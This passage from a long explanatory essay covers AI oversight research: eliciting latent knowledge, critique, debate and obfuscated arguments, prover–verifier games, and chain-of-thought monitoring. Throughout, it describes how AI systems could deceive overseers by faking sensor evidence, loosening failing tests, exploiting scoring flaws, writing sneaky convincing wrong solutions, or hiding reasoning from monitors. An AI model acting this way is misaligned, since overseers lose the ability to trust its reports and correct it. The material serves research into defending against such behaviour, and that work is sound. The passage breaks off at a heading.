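Christiano suggested training the system to produce a report along with each action. The novelist, for example, would list the works it had drawn on. Developers would have to reward an informative report even when it ruins the action's score, or the system would have an incentive to omit the classic. Taylor points out that nobody knows what such reports should contain in general. A list of literary sources exposes plagiarism but not a hidden message, let alone an offence the designers never thought of.

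*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes making up for rare detection with heavier penalties, a principle it takes from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. If a forbidden action gains the agent g and the overseer detects it with probability p, a penalty P makes the action a losing bet when

g − pP < 0, or P > g/p.

If one copied novel in 1,000 is caught, the penalty has to be more than 1,000 times the gain from copying. A penalty that large would deter an agent that could calculate the odds, but an agent that learns only from the rewards it receives has to be caught before the penalty can affect its behaviour. With a one-in-a-million chance of detection, 100,000 copied novels would carry about a 10% chance of a single penalty. If no available method can detect an offence, no penalty is large enough to deter it.

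The overseer could look at the agent's thinking as well as its output, so that she has all the information the agent has. As jessicat notes, she would then have to understand something about how the agent's mind works. For a neural network, that means getting information out of millions of numbers.

### The vault and the camera

Christiano and colleagues turned this into a more precise problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery too complicated for people to operate. The AI's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch predicted videos and judge which futures look good. The AI then searches for actions that lead to such futures and carries them out.

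Some of these actions will keep the diamond safe. Others will replace it with a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera. The videos look the same, so searching for good-looking videos gives no basis for choosing one kind of action over the other.

Yet the predictor must have the missing information, because it could not correctly predict that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a theft unless its calculations somehow took account of the picture in front of the lens. The researchers want to train an extra component, the reporter, that uses these calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Anyone can understand that question, and a "no" would be enough reason to reject the plan, even if people didn't know how the trick worked.

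#### Two reporters with the same marks

The obvious way to train a reporter is on cases where people are sure what happened. A weak AI operates the vault, people watch the video and the actions and label each case, and developers train the reporter until its answers match the labels. They then hope it will also answer truthfully in cases people can't judge.

Two kinds of reporter would pass this training. One, the direct translator, converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, this reporter locates the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The other, the human simulator, uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

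| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| An expert thief leaves a fake that nobody could detect on video | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training set contains only cases like those in the top two rows, because people can't reliably label the bottom one. Both reporters therefore get full marks, and nothing in the labels favours the honest one. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares the outcome to a coin toss, but the honest reporter's chances may be worse than that. If people mislabel 100 of 10,000 training cases because the video fooled them, the direct translator loses marks on all 100, while the human simulator loses none.

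The simulator, which imitates people, is also only one of many possible bad reporters, so ruling it out would leave the others. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* stresses that a reporter might reason in some other way of its own, answer every training question correctly and still fail on harder ones.

More sensors would help in practice. A scale under the pedestal would expose a picture in front of the lens, much as the joint positions exposed the robot that only seemed to put a block in its slot. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* gives counterexamples to two ideas for detecting tampering. One is to have an AI help design sensors and experiments that would reveal it. The other is to hope that hidden tampering resembles obvious tampering closely enough to be detected. Christiano and colleagues approve of having many independent sensors, but they don't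 want to depend on staying ahead of an AI that is searching for ways to fool them all.

### Training the honest reporter

The three researchers worked by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible world where that method would produce a bad reporter. The breaker doesn't have to show that this world is likely. To keep the examples simple, the researchers assumed that the predictor and the humans each reason with a Bayes net, a network of facts with probabilities for how each depends on others. The predictor's network may contain quite different facts from the human one.

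#### Let the trickster write the labels

In one proposal, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool human observers, and then write the labels. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses 9. An observer checks for 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing and concludes that nothing is wrong. The operator labels the camera as tampered with, so a reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong and the direct translator gets it right.

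The breaker responds by proposing a more diligent bad reporter. It still uses only human concepts, but it reasons with them as well as it can and checks all 100 weaknesses, so it finds number 9 and matches the operator's label. It will miss only the tricks that the predictor fails to recognise, and the direct translator will miss those too, so the training data again can't distinguish the two reporters.

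The diligent reporter gives a wrong answer when the AI uses a trick that no person could have thought of. The researchers suggest one that uses an unknown property of transistors to corrupt the camera's memory. The diligent reporter has no concept of this property, so it would report that the diamond is safe.

The builder can try to close the gap by having other AI systems teach the operator more science. But the predictor may have acquired its knowledge with fewer resources than anyone would need to discover and explain it, so the operator may still not understand some tricks after any reasonable amount of resources has been spent. The researchers reached this conclusion even assuming that the assistants were honest and that methods for training them, such as AI debate, worked as intended.

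#### Charge for computation

Instead of looking for better labels, the builder can give the honest reporter an advantage in training. To answer a single question, the human simulator has to reason its way through a person's whole picture of the situation. The direct translator should be able to look the answer up, because the predictor has already worked it out. So training could minimise

errors on the labelled questions + λ × computation used,

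where λ sets how heavily computation counts. If both reporters make no errors, the cheaper one wins.

The breaker replies that looking things up takes more computation as the predictor grows. Suppose the simulator takes a billion steps to imitate a person, and the translator takes one step for every thousand facts in the predictor's network. With ten billion facts, the translator takes ten million steps, far fewer than the simulator. With ten trillion, it takes ten billion steps, ten times as many as the simulator. The simulator still takes a billion steps because the human picture of the world hasn't changed.

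This counterexample is weaker than the one about the trickster, as Christiano and colleagues admit. It works only if the human side of the reasoning is fairly easy. If the training set contained problems that are very hard to work out from a video, the simulator would need more and more computation to solve them, while the translator could reuse the work the predictor had already done. Nobody had shown how to build such a training set or that building one was impossible.

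Later proposals had similar problems. Some tried to expose a human simulator by testing whether the reporter was useful for predicting people. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* argues that a bad reporter could contain a simulation of a person so scrambled that it would do badly on those tests, so a poor score would not rule out a human simulator.

These arguments are theoretical and concern a deliberately simplified AI. They establish that correct answers where people can check don't guarantee honest answers where they can't, but they don't show how often a real model would become a human simulator. When the report came out, Christiano put the chance that the problem can be solved in the worst case at perhaps 50%, and he and his coauthors also thought it possible that simple training would work well enough in practice.

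### Getting hidden knowledge out of real models

Experiments on language models have begun to show what works. The simplest method is to ask the model. In Mehta's trials, this worked almost every time when models were asked whether a hint had been present. But anyone could see the hint by rereading the original question, so this case belongs in the top rows of the vault table. Operators need more help with what they can't see, such as whether the hint changed the answer. Models that had given the hinted answer without mentioning the hint admitted that it had changed their answer only 17% of the time, though some of the denials may have been true.

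Operators with access to a model's activations can go further. Using the J-lens, which turns activations into words, Anthropic's researchers found signs of a test model's hidden habit of exploiting flaws in its scoring. The result is striking, but it covers only one planted habit in one model, so it doesn't provide a success rate.

The test conditions also favoured the method. The researchers already knew the model's secret, so they could recognise the right words, and English had words for it. If a model's knowledge about a transistor had no human name, a list of English words could at best show the nearest thing to it. That case is hard to test because experimenters must know the truth to score an answer, and the problem matters most where nobody knows it. They can partly test it by hiding facts from a group of checkers and seeing whether the checkers can recover them from the model.

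### When people rely on what they can't follow

Many people conclude from these difficulties that operators can't rely on an AI's results if they can't follow its reasoning. This pessimistic conclusion rests on two assumptions. The first is that AI systems will do valuable work that people can't follow. The essay *AGI Ruin* supports this with the example of Go, where programs kept improving after they reached human level, and it expects that neither human ability nor human learning speed will be a limit for AI. The second assumption is that people can't judge a result from reasoning they can't follow, which is nearly true by definition.

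The argument also depends on operators having no other good evidence. The vault story is meant to meet this condition, because both the video and the reporter can mislead them. Finally, a bad result has to be likely enough to worry about. A random plan would seldom fool a camera, but an AI that searches for plans that look good will find the deceptive ones if they are easier to carry out than the honest ones. The conclusion that relying on the result is a gamble follows only if all of these assumptions hold.

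People have relied on things they couldn't follow for a long time, and with good reason. A chess player may take an engine's advice to give up a knight without understanding it. A patient takes a specialist's word that a shadow on a scan is harmless. In both cases the assumption about other evidence is false:

| | Chess engine | Specialist doctor | AI guarding the vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the user find out how it went? | Yes, usually by the end of the game | Often, but sometimes years later | Only through sensors that the AI can affect |
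| Can anyone else judge the advice? | Yes, by playing on from the position or using another engine | Yes, other specialists | Perhaps nobody |
| What can one mistake cost? | A game | A life | The diamond |

The chess player relies on a long record of games, whose results nobody disputes. The engine also can't win by deceiving him about where the pieces are. The patient has less direct evidence, because people often recover after bad treatment and die after good treatment. But other people have checked the doctor. Examiners who could follow her reasoning tested her before she could practise, colleagues can look at the same scan, and she may lose her licence if she lies.

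An AI can also earn trust through its record, if people can find out how its work turned out, but the record has to be long. An agent that gets 3% of its changes wrong still has about a 5% chance of making 100 in a row without a failure, so 100 good changes in a row can rule out a failure rate that high with only about 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 good changes in a row. Even a record that long is weak evidence about a new kind of task, or about an agent that behaves differently when a bad change is unlikely to be noticed.

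Unlike the chess engine's record, the vault's record is no use as evidence, because a thousand days of video showing a diamond are just more of the video that is in doubt. One visit by someone who can test the stone would be better evidence. Similarly, a year of passed tests is weak evidence about the billing agent if the agent could edit the tests, whereas a year of bank statements without a double charge is good evidence about the payments.

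The pessimists are right about work that nobody can judge and whose results reach people only through channels that the AI controls, but not about every argument that people can't follow. The operators of the particle accelerator could build a small version and measure the beam without understanding why the design works. They would learn whether it accelerates particles, but not whether it has other effects they didn't think to measure.

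## Helping a weaker checker: critique, debate and prover–verifier training

Scalable oversight is a group of methods meant to let people supervise AI work that they couldn't judge unaided, possibly with help from other AI systems. The methods share the idea that a weak verifier can judge a strong prover (the party that offers an answer and argues for it) if the verifier's job is made easier. To simplify that job, people can break the work into small pieces, have a rival AI attack it, or train the prover to write in a form that is easy to check.

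### Critique and decomposition

Suppose a second AI reviews the 400-line billing change as a critic. It reports that each of the company's two payment servers keeps its own lock, so a customer could still be charged twice if two requests reached different servers. The programmer can now check where the code keeps the lock instead of searching all 400 lines for a fault. She rejects the change if the lock is in each server's memory. If it is in a database that both servers use, the critic was wrong, and the check took her two minutes.

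She also learns something when the critic finds nothing. Suppose 80% of the agent's changes are good, and the critic finds the fault in 70% of the bad ones and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 changes, the critic passes 80 good ones and 6 bad ones, so about 93% of what it passes is good. A critic with the same blind spots as the agent might find only 30% of the bad changes, and then about 85% of what it passed would be good.

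Sometimes the programmer won't be able to judge the criticism either. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) point out in *AI safety via debate* that a claimed flaw can itself be flawed, and she may need another system to explain how. For example, the agent might answer the critic by naming a setting that makes the two servers share a lock, and she could look up that setting.

Decomposition divides a task into parts that are small enough for a person to do or check. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a version called factored cognition, in which a person splits a hard task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. The programmer might split her review into four questions:

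- Which parts of the code can charge a customer?
- Does each of them take the lock first?
- What happens to the lock if a payment fails?
- Which tests changed, and how?

Colleagues or AI systems can answer these separately, and she combines the answers. The last question exposes the loosened test, but only because she thought to ask it. Small errors also add up. If the review is sound only if all 20 answers are right, and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the review is sound about 82% of the time.

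People can't personally answer every question in a very large task. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, the AI researcher Beth Barnes described a way around this called iterated distillation and amplification. Developers train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks, and the person then hands subtasks to copies of that model. A second model learns to imitate this team, which lets it handle tasks one layer deeper, and developers can repeat the process. But mistakes a model learns in one round can carry over into the next.

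### How a debate works

A debate examines only the part of an argument that the two sides disagree about. In the simplest version that Irving and colleagues describe, it has five steps:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
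5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so both get better at winning.

Debate is meant to make honesty the best strategy. Whether it does depends on the central claim of "AI Safety via Debate", that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose the judge can tell whether a single number is prime but has no time to count all the primes up to 64. Debater A says there are 19, and debater B says there are 18. At each turn, A has to divide its count between the two halves of the range, and B picks the half it disputes.

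| Range | A's count | A's count for the lower half | A's count for the upper half | Half that B disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 | 8 | Upper |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 | 4 | Upper |
| 49–64 | 4 | 2 | 2 | Lower |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Lower |
| 49–52 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Lower |
| 49–50 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Lower |

A now claims that 49 is prime. The judge notes that 49 is 7 × 7, and A loses. The judge only had to check one number and confirm that each pair of halves added up. Because A's total was wrong, at least one half was wrong at every turn, so B always had something to dispute. Even a range of a billion numbers takes only about 30 turns.

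*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example closer to the programmer's work. One AI writes a large code change and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the coder goes through the function step by step to show that it doesn't. The reviewer then disputes one step, a call to a library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company's live system runs a different version of the library. The judge looks up the version number without having to understand the rest of the change.

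The judge needs to see real evidence by the end of the debate. Irving and colleagues say debate fails if the debaters can fake what they reveal, and that debating how a coin landed is useless if the judge never sees the coin. A version number on a live server meets this condition, but the video from the diamond vault might not.

Stopping a debate too early can also give the wrong result. In another of their examples, two systems debate where someone should go on holiday. Bali looks better than Alaska until one debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Alaska then looks better until the other replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. A judge would change sides after each statement, so the debate should continue until one debater can add nothing that could change the judge's mind.

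### What debate could settle in theory

Irving and colleagues compared debate with the classes of problems that computer scientists study. A judge who works alone and quickly can settle problems in P. With a certificate from a single prover, the judge can also settle problems in NP. In a debate of two statements, A makes a statement x about question q, and B replies with y. If H is the judge's verdict, with 1 meaning that A wins, then A has a winning statement when

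there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each extra turn adds another layer of "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, even if that takes exponential time. This class includes working out who wins a game of Go under perfect play when the number of moves is limited.

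The theorem assumes optimal play, where both debaters always find the best possible statement, however much computation it takes, and a judge who follows a fixed procedure without mistakes. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve all of PSPACE.

"AI safety via debate" tested the method on images of handwritten digits, with a program as the judge. The program saw only the few pixels of each image that the debaters chose to reveal. With six pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% when the pixels were random to 88.9% when the debaters chose them. The debaters couldn't invent pixels, so this was an easy setting for the paper's central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

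### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting debate, B could win because it knew which half of A's count was wrong. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reports on debates in which people argued physics questions before human judges and the honest side lacked this kind of knowledge.

They first found and fixed several simpler tricks. For example, some debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the researchers added cross-examination. For AI debaters, this means saving a copy of the system from when it made the statement. The opponent can question this copy, which has no record of the later debate and so can't adjust its meaning to fit.

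They had no fix for obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that neither debater can find. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Mathematicians have a fast test which shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, picks some number X and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.

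The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which without factoring the number. Each further split forces another guess. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, an honest debater who picks a step at random has a 0.1% chance of exposing the error.

A judge could learn to reject this argument, since factoring is known to be hard. Barnes and Christiano found the physics arguments harder to dismiss. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument on every question they studied, and they saw no reliable way to distinguish these from honest ones. Honest arguments can also be long, with many steps that all have to be right. Checking individual steps rarely helps the judge tell the two apart, because nearly every step in an obfuscated argument is correct too.

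They also give a recipe for such arguments. The debater picks a claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues for that claim, then repeats the process. After ten rounds, a debater with a wrong answer will on average have made five false claims, none of them obviously false.

The problem is worst when experts know something from experience but can't break it into steps a layperson could check. A payments engineer may rightly distrust a design at a glance but need days to explain why in writing. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough for someone to find a single flaw in it, or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

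### Two theoretical replies

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) have one debater write out every step of an argument, while the other looks for a wrong step and shows it to a person. They prove that an honest debater can win against an opponent with unlimited computing power, without doing much more computation than it takes to solve the problem. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is, so a person might read only a few sentences of an AI-drafted contract, whether it is ten pages long or a thousand. They extend the result to human judgements that vary from one occasion to the next.

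This avoids obfuscation because the honest debater can go through every step itself. But it requires the whole argument to exist in a form that people could check given enough time. For the billing change, the agent would have to document how and why every part of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument people could judge may be far too long for an AI to write, even if the AI's own version is short. An AI that relies on concepts no person has may be unable to write such an argument at all.

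The 2025 paper returns to short debates and gives the two sides different jobs:

1. The prover breaks its claim into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator states how likely each one is to be true.
3. The prover picks one and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until a person can judge what is left.

If the prover is right about the direction of the estimator's error, it gains in proportion to the size of that error, and if it is wrong, it loses. Suppose the prover offers ten claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a probability of 90%. If the prover picks a claim at random and says its probability is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average it gains nothing. The estimator only has to give probabilities in which the prover can't find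 a mistake, and it can do this without finding the false claim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this against any dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation. But a cautious estimator could give low probabilities to the steps of a correct argument, and an honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

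Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that ρ is 4 in this case, so a 1% chance of error in each study means at most a 4% chance that the majority changes. In a proof with 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100, so a 1% chance of error at each step could make the conclusion worthless. If the prover has no stable argument, the protocol rejects even a true claim, which is safe but not useful.

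The theorem also assumes that an honest prover can answer every smaller claim that might come up. The upper limit on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2³^q^, where q is the number of claims at each split. The factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so the prover should split its argument into only a few parts at a time. A revision from July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which defined stability differently. The proofs don't establish how many real arguments about code, law or strategy are stable.

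### Debates with real judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier debate experiments, which had mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 by letting the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate did better than consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer whether or not it is right.

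Khan and colleagues (2024) also used a hidden text. They found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and helped them more when the researchers had optimized the debaters to be persuasive. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate without a hidden text, and judges didn't consistently do better than when they answered directly. A hidden text probably makes debate easier to judge, because the debaters can settle points by quoting it. Operators often face the harder case, where the AI's advantage is better reasoning.

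Carro and colleagues studied this harder case with 507 people and Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market in supersonic flight. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic, for instance that supersonic airliners had never existed. Each person chose between two statements, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and chose again. In a debate, each side had three turns of at most 100 words.

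| What people did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate (answers combined into group votes) | 43.1% | 62.5% |

Carro and colleagues calculated the group votes afterwards from participants' individual answers. The improvement was statistically significant both for people who answered the same question again after a debate and for the group votes. This is encouraging, because the debaters had no hidden text and no training in debate. But people who had read a debate were still wrong about 42% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They had also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, so they had more room to improve. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 92 and 80 people, too few to conclude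 much from the nine-point gap between their final scores.

People who were more confident were right more often. In a larger sample that included people who went on to discuss the debate with others, 61.3% of judgements after the debate were right. Among people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right, but they made up only 27.6% of the sample. An operator could act on the confident judgements and send the rest to someone else, though most cases would then need a second reviewer.

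Carro and colleagues also had language models judge the debates, since models could judge far more of them than people could. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could have been chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell significantly, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of models didn't reliably help. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a copy that alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a copy that alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. More varied panels showed the opposite pattern.

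AI judges did better in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a trial on disputed claims about COVID-19. Language models given the backgrounds and beliefs of particular people were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. But the models may already have known a lot about COVID-19, so their final score doesn't show how much the debate helped them.

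All of these trials used debate to answer questions, but its inventors intended it for training models. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker model as the judge. The debaters became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less of this exploitation than a standard method in which an AI provides the feedback.

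### Training a prover to be checkable

A prover can also learn to write arguments that a weaker reader can check without a rival's help. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems.

At first, the model was rewarded only for right answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions got longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to check a solution became slower and made more mistakes. The training hadn't rewarded the model for being either clear or hard to follow.

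The prover–verifier game adds a reward for clarity. It has three roles:

- The helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
- The sneaky prover tries to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
- The verifier, a much smaller model, tries to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

The two provers are the same language model with different instructions. In the main experiment, the verifier's pretraining used about a thousandth as much compute as the prover's.

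Each round has two phases. First, the verifier learns to score correct solutions higher than wrong ones, using examples from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds. Then the prover is trained in both its roles against the new verifier. The models start afresh in each round, but the verifier's examples include wrong solutions that fooled earlier verifiers.

The reward for the prover depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role, including that one:

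| | Correctness fits the role | Correctness doesn't fit the role |
|---|---|---|
| V′ is above zero | V′ | −V′ |
| V′ is zero or below | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover gains when it convinces the verifier of a correct solution and loses when it convinces the verifier of a wrong one. The reverse is true for a sneaky prover. If the verifier learns to catch sneaky solutions, the helpful prover has to write in a way that the sneaky prover can't easily imitate.

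Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers, and after the first round a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size withstood all their attacks within the time allowed. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to some attacks until much later. Training was unstable with a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust. Poorly chosen training settings may explain these failures, but a very small verifier may also be unable to follow the solutions.

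#### Did it help people?

The verifier was a stand-in for a human reader. In the main human test, Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgements from 75 paid reviewers, who all had the same 45-second limit for judging a solution. They left out four reviewers who did no better than chance. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the training rounds went on, even though the training used no human ratings. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to check as the original model's, and more of them were correct.

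The evidence that people found later sneaky solutions harder to catch is weaker. It comes from a pilot study with ten reviewers, who saw the rounds in order over about a month, so learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed.

The result looks very different from Wen and colleagues' finding that training for approval can make errors harder for people to catch. The main difference is that the helpful prover's reward depended on both correctness and the verifier's score. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the score alone, and in each round the prover eventually learned to get high scores with mostly wrong answers. They needed an answer key to prevent this, which limits the method. A company could train on past billing faults with known causes, but it has no answer key for strategy memos.

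### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model Kirchner and colleagues trained only for correctness, a loss they call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the loss at about 20 percentage points, with the helpful prover right 60% of the time and the other model 80%. A developer might not accept such a loss, and an operator might prefer clearer but less accurate solutions only if she can catch most of the errors.

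Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the loss of accuracy from training for legibility might arise because the model used the same text both to work out the answer and to justify it. A separate model could instead turn rough working into a clear proof.

To test this idea, Kim and Lee trained a solver only to produce correct answers, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a smaller verifier could check them. A sneaky translator, which knew the right answer, wrote convincing arguments for wrong ones.

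| Model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappeared, but the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. In Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game, the prover had no space for rough working before its proof, which they acknowledge may have lowered its score. They also didn't test whether people could check the translations more easily. The problems were again grade-school mathematics, and the models were small, so the result doesn't show whether the method works for code.

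Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it has the same final answer as the solver's solution, and 99.8% of translations did. This condition is much weaker than faithfulness to the solver's reasoning, because a translator could replace a lucky guess with a tidy proof and still meet it.

### Which methods can run during a task?

| Method | While the agent works | In training or audit |
|---|---|---|
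| Critique | Yes, before each approval | Yes |
| Decomposition | Yes, if the parts take less time than the operator has | Yes |
| Debate | For occasional important decisions | Yes, and this was its original purpose |
| Prover–verifier game | No, but the trained prover and verifier can both be in use | Yes |

Debate is slow if a person has to judge it. A debate in Carro and colleagues' experiment could contain 600 words, which takes about two and a half minutes to read. If an agent takes 300 actions, reading a debate about each one would take a person more than 12 hours. It would be much more practical to hold one debate about whether to switch the live payment system to the new code.

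Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly for training. After training, a model could state its answer without a debate, because it would have learned to choose answers that survive one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) would keep the second debater running while the model is in use, but without a human judge. Users would trust the answer unless that debater pointed out a flaw. This could be fast enough for online checking, but the operator would depend on the second debater to notice and report any flaw.

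The prover–verifier game can't run in the ten minutes before a meeting, but models already trained with it can help. The agent could write its paragraph in the style it learned from the game, and the small verifier could score the paragraph using very little compute. The programmer would still need evidence that the score is reliable for payment code, since the training data of a verifier trained on school mathematics may not have included any loosened tests.

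## Automated monitors that read the reasoning

A verifier that scores the paragraph above the billing change reads only what the agent presented for approval. A monitor, usually another language model, can also read the agent's reasoning trace, where the agent may have written an hour earlier that it would relax a test that kept failing. The monitor often reads the agent's actions too, and it raises an alert when something looks wrong. Software can then block the action, make the agent try again or call a person.

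People use automated monitors to read an agent's reasoning mainly because agents write more than anyone could read in time. A monitor can keep up with the agent, so its alerts can arrive early enough to change the outcome. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company monitors all internal use in which Astra has tools this way, and the system pages people who can stop a task.

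OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace leaves out part of the computation, so it isn't fully faithful, but a monitor that knows 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it. Likewise, the coding agent's trace could omit most of the agent's reasons for placing the lock where it did, and the monitor could still predict the loosened test if the trace contained one line about relaxing it.

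Monitorability also depends on the reader. A complete and accurate trace in a private shorthand would be faithful, but useless to a monitor that couldn't read it. A trace may also help predict one behavior but not another. For example, the line about the test doesn't help a monitor predict whether the agent will use the password to the live payment system.

### Why bad intentions might show in a trace

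In July 2025, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), which argues for monitoring reasoning traces. The paper starts from the claim that a model has to write down intermediate steps to complete a sufficiently hard task. This claim rests on the design of the Transformer, which nearly all leading language models use. Information about each token moves up through a fixed stack of layers, and a result from a late layer can't return to an early one unless the model writes it out as a token, which then enters at the bottom with the rest of the text. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each can do one step of a calculation. A calculation with 1,000 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, then takes about ten passes through the stack, and the written text has to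 carry the results from one pass to the next.

This would stop being true of models that can do long reasoning in their activations without writing anything. Researchers have built experimental versions of such models. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers several times before writing a token (Fortune, 2026). Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried mainly about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

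Korbak and colleagues also assume that people can understand the written steps. Models learn from human text before they learn to reason at length, so by default they use words in roughly the way people do. But reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result does nothing to keep the words readable, and much more of it might make models drift away from ordinary English. Solutions in the prover–verifier experiments similarly became harder to read when only right answers were rewarded.

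The argument also depends on the worst actions being hard. This is plausible for an AI that secretly copies itself to another computer, which would have to plan ahead and avoid detection. Korbak and colleagues call it an open question whether all of the most serious harms require so much reasoning, and they expect more exceptions as people trust AI with higher-stakes work. The loosened test is an everyday exception, because an agent can change one number in a test with hardly any thought and the consequences for customers may still be serious.

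Finally, the harmful part of the reasoning has to appear in the trace. A model could write steps that look harmless and do the incriminating part internally. In practice, models that exploited flaws in their scoring or fell for malicious instructions on a website have often written this down, in phrases such as "Let's hack". Training that rewards only the result gives a model no incentive to keep such thoughts out of its trace. It isn't clear how often these models needed to write the thoughts down and how often they only tended to, which matters because a tendency is easier to lose.

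Training can remove the tendency in several ways. Developers might reward traces for being short or inoffensive, or show them to the people who rate answers, whose ratings then shape later models. Even rewarding only the final answer for looking good can also change the trace, because the same weights produce both. Korbak and colleagues don't rule out training on traces, since it might also make models reason more safely. They recommend using monitoring alongside other safety methods, and warn that a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety when the model could have done the task without writing out its reasoning.

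### Scoring a monitor

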